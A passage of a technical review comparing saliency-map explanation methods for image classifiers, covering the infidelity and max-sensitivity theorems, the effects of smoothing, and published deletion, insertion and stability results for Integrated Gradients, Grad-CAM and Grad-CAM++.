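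Minimising infidelity gives a more interesting answer. Because infidelity is a mean squared error, finding the best map is a least-squares regression of the score changes on the picture changes $I$. Yeh and colleagues give the solution as

$$\Phi^*(x)=\big(\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[II^{\top}\,\bar g(x,I)\big],\qquad \bar g(x,I)=\int_0^1\nabla f\big(x-(1-t)I\big)\,dt$$

Here $\bar g(x,I)$ is the average gradient on the straight line from the altered picture $x-I$ to $x$. This is Integrated Gradients with the altered picture as its baseline, before multiplying by the pixel differences. The formula combines these averages over all the changes the tester might make, giving larger changes more weight. The matrix $\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]$ must be invertible, which means the changes must vary enough to separate the effects of different pixels. By this measure, the most faithful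 map is a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients that uses many baselines.

A single ReLU, $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, shows how this works. Its slope is 0 below zero and 1 above. Suppose the input is 0.1 and the tester subtracts 1 or adds 1, equally often. The average slope between −0.9 and 0.1 is 0.1, and the average slope between 0.1 and 1.1 is 1. The attribution with the lowest infidelity is the mean of these two slopes, 0.55. The plain gradient at 0.1 is 1, which correctly predicts a rise of 1 when the tester adds 1 but also predicts a fall of 1 when the tester subtracts 1, although the output falls by only 0.1. The gradient's infidelity is 0.405, twice the 0.203 of the best attribution.

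Other choices of $I$ lead to other familiar methods. Yeh and colleagues show that if the tester changes one pixel at a time by a vanishingly small amount, the best map is the plain gradient. If the tester sets one pixel at a time to zero, multiplying the best map by the pixel values gives occlusion, which records how far the score drops when each pixel is removed. A particular weighting of all subsets of pixels gives Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are not among these special cases.

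### Averaging maps over nearby inputs

SmoothGrad adds random noise to a picture many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives the usual reason for doing this: the gradient may fluctuate sharply at small scales, so its value at one point means less than its average nearby. Yeh and colleagues extend the idea to any map $\Phi$. With a kernel $k(x,z)$, a set of weights that sum to 1 over the neighbours $z$ of $x$, the smoothed map is

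$$\Phi_k(x)=\int \Phi(z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

Their theorem on stability states that

$$\text{SENS}(\Phi_k,x)\;\le\;\int \text{SENS}(\Phi,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

where SENS is max-sensitivity. The proof is short. Moving $x$ slightly moves all its neighbours by the same amount, and the size of an average change can't exceed the average size of the changes.

The right-hand side is the average sensitivity at neighbouring points, which may be larger than the sensitivity at $x$, so smoothing can make a map less stable. For $f(x)=e^x$, averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 multiplies both the gradient and its max-sensitivity by about 1.65 everywhere.

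The theorem on infidelity needs more conditions. Write $\Delta_I(x)=f(x)-f(x-I)$ for the actual change in output at $x$, and $e(z,I)=I^{\top}\Phi(z)-\Delta_I(x)$ for the error when a neighbour's map predicts that change. Two ratios matter:

$$C_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_I(z)-\Delta_I(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e(z,I)^2\big]},\qquad C_2=\frac{\mathbb{E}_I\big[(\mathbb{E}_z\,e(z,I))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e(z,I)^2\big]}$$

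$C_1$ is small when the network behaves much the same at $x$ and its neighbours while the maps vary a lot. $C_2$ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging, and it is small when the neighbours' errors point in opposite directions and cancel. The theorem is

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi_k,x)\;\le\;\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int \text{INFD}(\Phi,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

If the fraction is below 1, the smoothed map has lower infidelity than the neighbours' original maps on average. Yeh and colleagues state the condition as $C_1\le 1/\sqrt2$, but the proof needs $C_1<1/4$. At $C_1=0.5$, for example, the right-hand side is negative, but a mean squared error cannot be negative. They also use the largest $C_1$ and $C_2$ over all inputs, although the argument works for a single input with its own values.

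The theorem's conditions hold near the kink. At an input of 0.1, with changes of ±1 and an average over all inputs within 0.2, $C_1$ is 0.013, $C_2$ is 0.56 and the fraction is 0.73. The neighbours' gradients have an average infidelity of 0.387, so by the theorem the smoothed map's infidelity is at most 0.73 × 0.387, or about 0.28. Its actual infidelity is 0.243.

In the other direction, Yeh and colleagues also prove that if a map is much more sensitive than the network, its infidelity must be high somewhere near the input. Within 0.2 of the input 0.1, the gradient of the ReLU jumps by 1 while the output moves by at most 0.2. The theorem therefore guarantees an infidelity of at least 0.12 somewhere in that range, and the actual value close to the kink is 0.5.

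Their experiments support the claim about stability more strongly than the claim about infidelity. They smoothed Integrated Gradients maps on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) and ImageNet (full-size photographs).

| Dataset | Max-sensitivity before | After smoothing | Infidelity before | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
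| ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

With moderate smoothing, max-sensitivity for Integrated Gradients fell by nearly half on MNIST and ImageNet, but infidelity fell by less than 10% on every dataset. These are averages over 50 pictures, so a change from 0.24 to 0.23 is too small to count as an improvement. Smoothing therefore appears to have made Integrated Gradients more stable without a visible increase in infidelity. Infidelity fell more for plain gradients, from 2.38 to 1.89 on MNIST.

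Heavier smoothing eventually made the gradient maps less faithful. When Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, the maps' sensitivity kept falling, while their infidelity first fell and then rose.

Comparing different methods shows no consistent pattern either. The map that minimises infidelity when random squares are removed was the most stable on MNIST. On ImageNet it had by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but was the least stable, with the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33.

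### Stability from the model and stability from smoothing

Tan and Tian prove that a network's stability determines the stability of its explanations, so a stable network gives stable maps. For an unstable network, they prove that composing it with a kernel, which amounts to averaging its output over nearby inputs, gives strictly more stable maps. With Gaussian noise, the gradient of this averaged network is the SmoothGrad map, because the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients.

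However, the map may then be less faithful to the original network. Tan and Tian argue that this trade-off applies to any model and prove that it exists for SmoothGrad. They report that experiments with six explanation methods and four backbones (network architectures) agreed with the theory. They say they were the first to introduce the trade-off, but in 2021 *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* had already used a quadratic approximation of the network to derive a similar one, between a map's accuracy and its robustness.

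*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) also links stable explanations to networks whose outputs are likely to be close for nearby inputs. A gradient map is stable only if the gradient also changes slowly. For example, the output of $\max(0,x)$ never changes faster than its input, but its gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=0$. Yeh and colleagues show that if the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the max-sensitivity of the gradient map within radius $r$ is at most $Lr$, and its infidelity is at most a constant times $L^2$. Reducing the network's curvature lowers $L$, and therefore both bounds.

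One test used adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to mislead it. On MNIST, the max-sensitivity of Integrated Gradients fell from 2.05 to 0.16 and its infidelity from 1.78 to 0.21. Some of the drop in infidelity may reflect scale, since infidelity is a squared error that tends to shrink when the network's output changes less. Retraining also doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

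The disagreement over smoothing comes down to the definition of faithfulness. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Directly Optimizing Explanations for Desired Properties*, note that Tan and Tian's faithfulness metric is equivalent to gradient matching when the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. Gradient matching measures how far a map is from the plain gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}}(\Phi)=\int \|\Phi(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2\,dx$$

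By this measure, the plain gradient is perfectly faithful by definition. Smoothing therefore reduces faithfulness unless it leaves the gradient unchanged, as it does in a linear model. The trade-off is real in this case, but it follows almost directly from how faithfulness is defined.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, reach a similar conclusion from a similar definition. They define fidelity error as the distance between a smoothed map and its unsmoothed version, and prove an upper bound on it that grows in proportion to the amount of noise, for both gradients and Integrated Gradients. They measure stability by how little a map changes when the training data change, and for SmoothGrad they prove an upper bound on instability that shrinks as the noise grows. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, fidelity error did rise and instability did fall with more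 noise, though the upper bounds alone don't prove that they must.

The plain gradient is a questionable standard of faithfulness. The saturating function $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ has zero gradient at the point (1, 1), so when maps are scored by how closely they match the gradient, a map of zeros scores perfectly and Integrated Gradients has an error of 0.5. Yet of the two, only Integrated Gradients correctly predicts the effect of setting both inputs to zero.

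### Both results on one function

The ReLU example shows both effects at once. The table gives the attribution at an input of 0.1 when the gradient is averaged evenly over all inputs within a given radius. Max-sensitivity covers inputs within 0.2 of that point, and infidelity again uses changes of ±1.

| Averaging radius | Attribution at 0.1 | Max-sensitivity | Squared gap to the gradient | Infidelity |
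|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.405 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.243 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| 4 | 0.513 | 0.025 | 0.238 | 0.204 |

Stability improves as the radius increases. Faithfulness gets steadily worse if it is defined as closeness to the gradient at 0.1, but it improves up to a radius of 1 if it is defined as predicting the effect of changes of ±1.

The difference comes from the size of the tester's changes. Subtracting 1 moves the input across the kink, where the slope at 0.1 no longer applies. Changes of ±0.05 keep the input to the right of the kink, so the plain gradient predicts every change exactly and all the smoothed maps do worse. This is consistent with Yeh and colleagues' theorem, which compares the smoothed map's infidelity with the average infidelity of the maps at neighbouring inputs. They expect that average to be close to the infidelity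 at the point itself, but here some neighbours are next to the kink, where the gradient gives wrong predictions even for small changes.

The same split appears if one attribution has to describe the slope at every input within 0.2 of 0.1. Three quarters of those inputs have a slope of 1 and the rest have a slope of 0. An attribution of 1 has a mean squared error of 0.25. The averaged value of 0.75 has an error of 0.188, the lowest possible, because the mean minimises squared error. Averaging therefore makes the attribution more accurate across the neighbourhood but less accurate at 0.1 itself, where the slope is 1.

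As the radius grows, the attribution approaches 0.5 at every input, which is the constant map again.

### Choosing the mix directly

SmoothGrad has one setting, the amount of noise, which affects stability and faithfulness together. Tadesse and colleagues instead define a loss for each property, choose a weight for each loss and compute the maps that minimise the weighted sum. For stability and gradient matching over a set of inputs $x_n$, the sum is

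$$\lambda_F\sum_n\|\Phi(x_n)-\nabla f(x_n)\|^2+\lambda_R\sum_{n,m}s_{nm}\,\|\Phi(x_n)-\Phi(x_m)\|^2$$

where $s_{nm}$ says how much the similarity of inputs $n$ and $m$ counts. Both terms can be zero only if the gradient is the same at all the inputs compared, as in a linear model. For any other function, some trade-off is unavoidable under these definitions.

In their main experiments, all pairs of inputs count equally. The best compromise then has a simple form:

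$$\Phi(x_n)=\bar g+q\,\big(\nabla f(x_n)-\bar g\big)$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the whole set, and $q$ runs from 1 (plain gradients) to 0 (a constant map, the same for every input). The instability loss is $q^2$ times that of plain gradients, and the faithfulness loss is $(1-q)^2$ times that of the constant map. Small steps away from plain gradients therefore add little faithfulness loss. At $q=0.9$, the instability loss is 19% lower than with plain gradients, and the faithfulness loss is 1% of the constant map's. At $q=0.5$, the instability loss is 75% lower, and the faithfulness loss is 25% of the constant map's.

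SmoothGrad often misses these combinations. Tadesse and colleagues tested it on simple functions of three variables, using a grid of a million inputs. For a sum of cubes, more noise made the maps less faithful and no more stable. The gradient of $x^3$ is $3x^2$, and noise with standard deviation $\delta$ adds $3\delta^2$ to every attribution, so the differences between maps don't change. For a sum of exponentials, SmoothGrad could become worse on both properties, because noise multiplies every map by the same factor above 1. A sum of sines does show the trade-off. Its gradients are cosines, which noise shrinks towards zero, so the maps become more similar to each other but further from the true gradient.

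Unlike max-sensitivity, this measure of stability gives two inputs at opposite ends of the grid as much weight as two close neighbours when all pairs count equally. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Tadesse and colleagues used weights based on the distance between pictures, which brings the measure closer to the usual meaning of stability.

### What the theorems leave open for the three methods

The smoothing theorems compare a method with a smoothed version of itself. None of them ranks Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++ against Integrated Gradients.

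These results don't carry over to Grad-CAM just because its maps look smooth. Grad-CAM's maps look smooth because enlarging a 7×7 grid blends neighbouring positions within one map, whereas SmoothGrad averages the maps of different inputs. Tadesse and colleagues treat similarity between neighbouring pixels as a separate property, and SmoothGrad did not improve it in their ResNet-50 example. A smooth highlighted region can also still move when the image changes slightly.

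Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure this kind of smoothness. Their "explanation gap" is the difference between the average spatial frequency of a method's maps and that of plain gradient maps. On ResNet-50, the gap was 0.130 for Grad-CAM and 0.010 for Integrated Gradients. On a vision transformer, it was 0.041 and 0.001, respectively. They interpret a large gap as a loss of faithfulness, but this again treats the plain gradient as the standard. The measure also ignores position, so shifting a map's pattern to another part of the picture would leave the gap unchanged. The results confirm that Grad-CAM's maps are much coarser than plain gradient maps, but they don't show whether Grad-CAM marks the right region.

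Smoothing over inputs can also be applied to the CAM methods. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate halves of ImageNet and compared the networks' maps of the same pictures. Smoothing raised the top-k overlap, with $k=500$, from 0.085 to 0.163 for Integrated Gradients, from 0.110 to 0.158 for Grad-CAM and from 0.127 to 0.221 for Grad-CAM++. However, the structural similarity of the Grad-CAM maps fell slightly, from 0.872 to 0.846. These results measure stability under retraining, which may differ from stability under small changes to the picture.

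Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee for any attribution method. They sparsify and smooth the method's maps, then certify that a pixel's importance stays the same under any change to the image up to a fixed size. They tested 12 methods on five ImageNet networks. The guarantee covers only the processed map, not an ordinary Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients map.

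The formulas give Grad-CAM one advantage on networks like ResNet-50. The weights for a given class come from the final linear layer and are the same for every picture, and the feature maps change continuously with the input, so the Grad-CAM map can't jump before rescaling. Integrated Gradients attributions can jump. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0), the input (1.01, 1) gets attributions of 1.01 and 0, while the almost identical input (1, 1.01) gets 0 and 1.01. However, continuity doesn't limit how fast a Grad-CAM map changes, and in VGG even the weights can jump, because they depend on which ReLUs are active in the fully connected layers.

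## Deletion and insertion results for the three methods

Any ranking of the three methods has to come from experiments, because the theorems don't provide one. Many experiments on faithfulness use deletion and insertion, where a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Integrated Gradients usually does better on deletion and the two CAM methods on insertion, though the size of the gap varies widely between studies.

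### The pattern in 2022

In *POLY-CAM*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) proposed a CAM method with finer maps and compared it with 13 existing methods on 2,000 ImageNet images. In both the deletion and insertion tests, they changed 224 pixels at a time and took the replacement values from a blurred copy of the image.

| Method | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion |
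|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

Integrated Gradients has about half the deletion score of the CAM methods, which is better, but its insertion score is 0.13 to 0.17 lower than theirs, which is worse. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ score within 0.01 of each other throughout.

Englebert and colleagues consider the good deletion scores of gradient-based methods trivial, because these methods mark the pixels that most affect the output, which is what deletion tests. They take the low insertion scores to mean that the marked pixels are not enough to produce the prediction. They combine the two scores by subtracting deletion from insertion. On this combined score, Grad-CAM is higher than Integrated Gradients on VGG16 (0.40 vs. 0.31) but slightly lower on ResNet-50 (0.35 vs. 0.36).

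In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) tested nine methods, but not Grad-CAM++, on 12 ImageNet networks. They used zero as the replacement value, which is grey after the usual normalisation, and averaged the scores over ten of the networks, five of them adversarially trained.

On 2,000 correctly classified images, Grad-CAM had an insertion score of 0.57 and a deletion score of 0.07, compared with 0.53 and 0.06 for Integrated Gradients. On 2,000 random images, Grad-CAM scored 0.33 and 0.04, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.30 and 0.03. As in the VGG16 and ResNet-50 results, Grad-CAM did better on insertion and Integrated Gradients did better on deletion, but the differences here are much smaller.

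Nourelahi and colleagues nevertheless recommend Grad-CAM for any convolutional network. On the correctly classified pictures, it tied for first place with RISE, a slower method that runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of the picture. Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.25, and Integrated Gradients had 4.5.

Half of that ranking comes from two localisation tests, which compare the map with a hand-drawn box around the object. Without them, the average rank is 2.5 for Grad-CAM and 4 for Integrated Gradients. On the random pictures, the ranks are 3 and 3.5. Much of Grad-CAM's large overall lead therefore comes from locating the object, which is a different property from faithfulness.

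### Newer results

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) proposes attributing a prediction to wavelet coefficients, which describe a picture's edges and textures at several scales, instead of pixels. For comparison, Kasmi and colleagues scored all three methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, including the vision transformer DeiT, again with zero as the replacement value. Each table cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score.

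| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.413 / 0.279 | 0.452 / 0.268 | 0.087 / 0.087 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.495 / 0.423 | 0.562 / 0.507 | 0.305 / 0.304 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.364 / 0.303 | 0.350 / 0.300 | 0.113 / 0.113 |
| DeiT | 0.352 / 0.190 | 0.313 / 0.269 | 0.095 / 0.092 |

Integrated Gradients has by far the best deletion score on every network, but by far the worst insertion score. Its two scores are also nearly equal, which is a warning sign.

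To see why, suppose both tests use the same replacement value. When insertion has restored a fraction $t$ of the pixels, the network sees the top-ranked fraction $t$. When deletion has the same fraction left, the network sees the bottom-ranked fraction $t$. If $p$ is the class probability with only those pixels visible, then

$$\text{insertion}-\text{deletion}=\int_0^1\big[p(\text{top }t)-p(\text{bottom }t)\big]\,dt$$

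A random pixel order has equal insertion and deletion scores on average, and reversing a ranking swaps its two scores. On ResNet-18, Integrated Gradients has a better (lower) deletion score than Grad-CAM, 0.087 against 0.279. But reversing the Integrated Gradients ranking would also give a deletion score of 0.087, so in this experiment the good deletion score is no evidence that the map ranks the right pixels first.

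The maps were probably not random, though. Kasmi and colleagues also measured μ-Fidelity, the correlation between the total attribution of a random set of pixels and the drop in probability from setting those pixels to zero. Over the four networks, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.228, Grad-CAM++ 0.178 and Grad-CAM 0.164, while a random map would average about zero.

The replacement value can't be the whole explanation either. Nourelahi and colleagues also used zeros, yet Integrated Gradients had a gap between insertion and deletion of 0.47 on correctly classified pictures and 0.27 on random ones. Adversarial training, which makes gradients smoother, may account for part of the difference. But Grad-CAM's average gap of 0.107 in the wavelet experiment is also well below the 0.29 to 0.50 of the two 2022 studies. Something in the wavelet experiment's set-up seems to have made all the rankings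 look less informative, so a gap of zero is weak evidence against Integrated Gradients in general.

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding et al., 2025) trains a separate network to produce explanations and compares it with existing methods. Each image is divided into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, and each patch gets one value, so Integrated Gradients loses its fine detail. The ImageNet images come from a pool of 20,000. The framework can replace removed content with noise, a baseline value or interpolation. Each table cell again gives the insertion score, then the deletion score.

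| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.404 / 0.099 | 0.457 / 0.156 | 0.397 / 0.103 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.367 / 0.088 | 0.449 / 0.116 | 0.368 / 0.078 |

The gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients has shrunk to at most 0.01 on both the deletion and insertion scores. Grad-CAM++ has the highest insertion score on both networks and the worst deletion score.

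Guo and colleagues also rank the methods on ten faithfulness metrics, including deletion and insertion. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients has an average rank of 5.4, Grad-CAM 7.0 and Grad-CAM++ 8.3. On EfficientNet-B0, Grad-CAM is slightly ahead with 6.6, followed by Integrated Gradients with 7.0 and Grad-CAM++ with 7.8. A third ImageNet table, for DeiT, can't be used because its numbers are identical to those for EfficientNet on retina scans.

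### Why coarse and fine maps split

The split most likely comes from the maps' different levels of detail. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ rank neighbouring pixels alike, so insertion restores a connected region early on, and the network may recognise a head or a wheel in it. An Integrated Gradients map restores scattered dots, which show no complete part of the object until late in the test. Integrated Gradients has the advantage in deletion, probably because scattered gaps spoil many local patterns at once, whereas a connected gap leaves the rest of the object intact.

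Scattering alone can produce the split. Suppose, for example, that an object occupies the left six cells of a 12-cell strip. The class probability is 0.9 if at least three adjacent object cells are visible and 0.1 otherwise. One order goes from left to right, which puts the whole object first. The other takes every third cell (3, 6, 9, 12, then 1, 4, 7, 10, then 2, 5, 8, 11), regardless of where the object is.

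| Order | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Every third cell | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The scattered order breaks every run of three object cells by removing cells 3 and 6, while the left-to-right order has to remove four cells. The scattered order therefore has the better deletion score, even though it is not based on any information about the object. On insertion, the left-to-right order needs three cells to reach 0.9 and the scattered order needs nine.

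SmoothGrad's results fit this explanation. It works on individual pixels, like Integrated Gradients, but averaging over noisy copies of the image usually makes its maps less speckled. In Englebert and colleagues' tests on VGG16, it scored 0.54 on insertion and 0.20 on deletion, close to Grad-CAM. Taking gradients at the input therefore doesn't by itself explain the split.

Englebert and colleagues also varied the grid directly by building CAM maps from single layers of ResNet-50, using masking tests to set the weights. Moving two stages back from the last layer, which gives a finer grid, lowered the deletion score from 0.31 to 0.24 and the insertion score from 0.65 to 0.61. Going back further stopped helping, and at the earliest layer tested, both scores were worse than at the last one. Englebert and colleagues note that maps from early layers are much less specific to the class.

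Finer maps can score as well as coarser ones on insertion. On VGG16, Layer-CAM, which combines gradients and activations from several layers, had the same insertion score as Grad-CAM (0.58) and a deletion score of 0.14, against 0.18 for Grad-CAM. Layer-CAM adds detail inside a region that the later layers already highlight, so insertion still restores most of that region together.

The patch results also suggest that much of the usual difference between the two methods comes from how the maps arrange their high values, and less from which broad regions they highlight. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM perform about equally well when both have one value per patch. This isn't a controlled comparison with the pixel-level studies, because the images and test settings also differ.

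### How much of a good deletion score is damage

If removing scattered pixels can lower the probability regardless of what they show, part of Integrated Gradients' advantage on the deletion test comes from damage to the image and isn't evidence about the network. Reversing the ranking, so that the lowest-ranked pixels are deleted first, gives a rough check. This needs no new experiment when both tests use the same replacement value, because the reversed map's deletion score is then the same as the original map's insertion score.

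In Englebert and colleagues' tests, a reversed Integrated Gradients map would have a deletion score of 0.41 on VGG16 instead of 0.10, and 0.52 on ResNet-50 instead of 0.16. Both reversed scores are much worse than Grad-CAM's. The order of the pixels therefore matters a great deal, and the damage that any speckled ranking would cause cannot explain Integrated Gradients' low deletion scores. Replacing pixels with blurred ones probably limits that damage, since a blurred pixel is often close to the original.

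In the wavelet experiment, by contrast, reversing the map changes almost nothing, so the deletion advantage could come entirely from damage to the image. The same method can therefore have a low deletion score for different reasons, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

The reversed map is an imperfect control because it starts with the pixels that the method ranks as least important, so it may do less damage than a random order. A random order avoids this bias but has a different texture from a real map. For Integrated Gradients, a better control would be its map of another picture, which has a similar speckle but no information about the test picture. If that map lowered the probability almost as fast as the correct one, most of the drop would be due to general damage to the picture rather than the loss of important pixels.

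### Grad-CAM against Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ have grids of the same size, so the difference between dots and blobs matters much less in comparing them, but the results are still inconsistent. The two methods are practically tied in the 2022 tests with blur. In the wavelet experiment, Grad-CAM++ has the larger gap between insertion and deletion on ResNet-18 (0.184 against 0.134), and Grad-CAM has the larger gap on the other three networks.

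*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) gives one of the clearest comparisons because it includes a random order as a baseline. Ahmed and Syfullah trained a small network (298,470 parameters) to recognise 38 hand signs, took the maps from a 14×14 layer and tested them on 200 pictures. They describe the replacement for removed pixels as a blurred version of the picture.

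| Order | Deletion score | Insertion score | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | not tested |

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both beat the random order on both scores, and Grad-CAM does better than Grad-CAM++ on every measure. Ahmed and Syfullah attribute this to the size of the highlighted regions. The Grad-CAM++ maps cover only the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps cover the whole hand and a little around it. When they masked the picture with the Grad-CAM++ map, the network's confidence fell to almost nothing, so the network must also use the rest of the hand or the area around it.

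Scattered removal alone harms this network's predictions. If the probability started near 1 and fell in proportion to the pixels removed, the deletion score would be about 0.5. Removing pixels in random order gives a score of 0.211, and Grad-CAM's ranking lowers it by another 0.13.

A random pixel order should score about the same on deletion and insertion if both tests use the same replacement value. Here it scores 0.211 on deletion and 0.605 on insertion, so the two tests probably replaced pixels in different ways. Comparisons within each column are still valid, but subtracting deletion from insertion would be misleading.

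Grad-CAM++ produced the tighter map here, which is unusual because dropping negative gradients tends to broaden the map. One possible reason is that the network's activation function is Swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU whose output can be slightly negative. If the activations in a feature map sum to a negative number, the denominator in the Grad-CAM++ coefficient can approach zero even where the gradient is positive. A few coefficients could then become very large and let one or two feature maps dominate the final map. If so, the result applies more to Grad-CAM++ on Swish networks than to the method in general.

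On retina scans, Guo and colleagues found the opposite order for some networks. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ had an insertion score of 0.898 against 0.667 for Grad-CAM, and the deletion scores were almost equal, at 0.266 and 0.261. Grad-CAM++ was slightly better on both scores with DeiT and slightly worse on both with EfficientNet-B0. No method was consistently better across these studies, and the sign-language result is not enough to rank the methods for other kinds of network.

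### Better localisation need not raise the scores

Grad-CAM++ aims to cover whole objects and find every object of a class, which can make a heatmap look more complete without improving its deletion or insertion score. As in the photograph of two dogs, finding the second object improves only the deletion score, and only if the network would still predict the class from that object after the first is deleted.

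Covering more of a single object can even worsen a map's deletion score. Suppose a network recognises a dog by its head alone. One map ranks the head first, and another ranks the head and body equally. Both may match a box around the dog, but the second scores worse because the deletion test removes many irrelevant body pixels before it has removed the whole head.

The gain in localisation doesn't always appear either. Kasmi and colleagues ran the pointing game on 1,456 images from PASCAL VOC 2012, which has boxes marked around the objects. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had the same hit rates to three decimal places on all four networks, from 0.437 on VGG to 0.528 on ConvNeXt. The test uses only the highest point of each map, so it would miss an improvement in coverage. Even so, it is surprising that two methods with different weights gave identical results every time.

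Applied studies often judge a map by which part of the image it highlights. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) trains a network of 290,572 parameters to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, and cites Grad-CAM maps as evidence that its predictions rest on diseased parts of the leaf and not on the background. A plant expert would hope to see a map centred on a lesion, but a removal test is needed to check whether the predictions depend on the lesion.

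### What removal tests cannot show

Deletion and insertion scores depend on the network as well as the map. Nourelahi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between a network's average confidence and its average deletion score, and 0.78 for single images. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, so they do better on deletion and worse on insertion regardless of how good their maps are.

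In one of their examples, a photograph of a pay phone, an ordinary GoogLeNet and an adversarially trained one produce similar-looking CAM maps. Yet the adversarially trained network's map scores better on deletion, and the ordinary network's map scores better on insertion.

The probability may also fall only because the network handles the altered picture poorly. Even if the network handled missing pixels perfectly, a pixel could have one importance when removed and another when restored. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.9 to a boat on water, 0.6 to the boat alone and 0.1 to the water alone or to a blank picture. Removing the water from the full picture lowers the probability by 0.3, but adding it to a blank picture changes nothing, so no single importance value for the water describes both effects.

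Englebert and colleagues saw this in their own method, which has one version with weights from removal and another from insertion. For a picture of a crane, the removal version gave more weight to the hook and the insertion version to the mast and jib. The removal version also marked background more often. They conclude that a single map can't properly represent both kinds of importance.

A map with a good deletion score and a poor insertion score may therefore mark pixels that the network needs but that are not enough for a prediction by themselves. Integrated Gradients could be producing maps of this kind, while Grad-CAM could be marking a region that is enough by itself but leaves out other evidence. When the two scores disagree, the better method depends on which kind of importance the user wants to know about.

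## Stability results for the three methods

In FASS, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found Grad-CAM clearly more stable than Integrated Gradients under the kinds of image changes that cameras and file formats cause. They also tested LIME, which fits a simple model to many altered copies of an image, and GradientSHAP, which is related to Integrated Gradients but uses random sampling. They did not test Grad-CAM++, so the evidence on its stability comes from smaller studies.

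### Grad-CAM against Integrated Gradients in FASS

The pictures come from ImageNet (40,000), CIFAR-10 (10,000) and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects (up to 30,000). Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar give the total as about 70,000, but the parts add up to as many as 80,000, which also fits the 6.4 million maps they report computing. Three of the four networks are convolutional (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny), and the fourth is the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Each picture underwent five changes, each at a single strength:

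- a rotation by 15 degrees
- a sideways shift of 20 pixels
- a 50% increase in brightness
- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, where black is 0 and white is 1
- JPEG compression at quality 40

The results cover only pairs with an unchanged top class, and the FASS score is the mean of the three measures in the table.

| Dataset | Method | SSIM | "Spearman" | Top-100 overlap | FASS score |
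|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| ImageNet | Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| CIFAR-10 | Grad-CAM | 0.830 | 0.899 | 0.423 | 0.717 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 0.799 | 0.700 | 0.121 | 0.540 |
| COCO | Grad-CAM | 0.810 | 0.881 | 0.321 | 0.671 |
| COCO | Integrated Gradients | 0.703 | 0.579 | 0.051 | 0.444 |

The arithmetic shows that the "Spearman" column holds correlations already converted to a 0–1 scale. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, (0.706 + 0.603 + 0.060)/3 is 0.456, which matches the published FASS score up to rounding. If 0.603 were the raw correlation, its converted value would be 0.80 and the FASS score would be 0.52.

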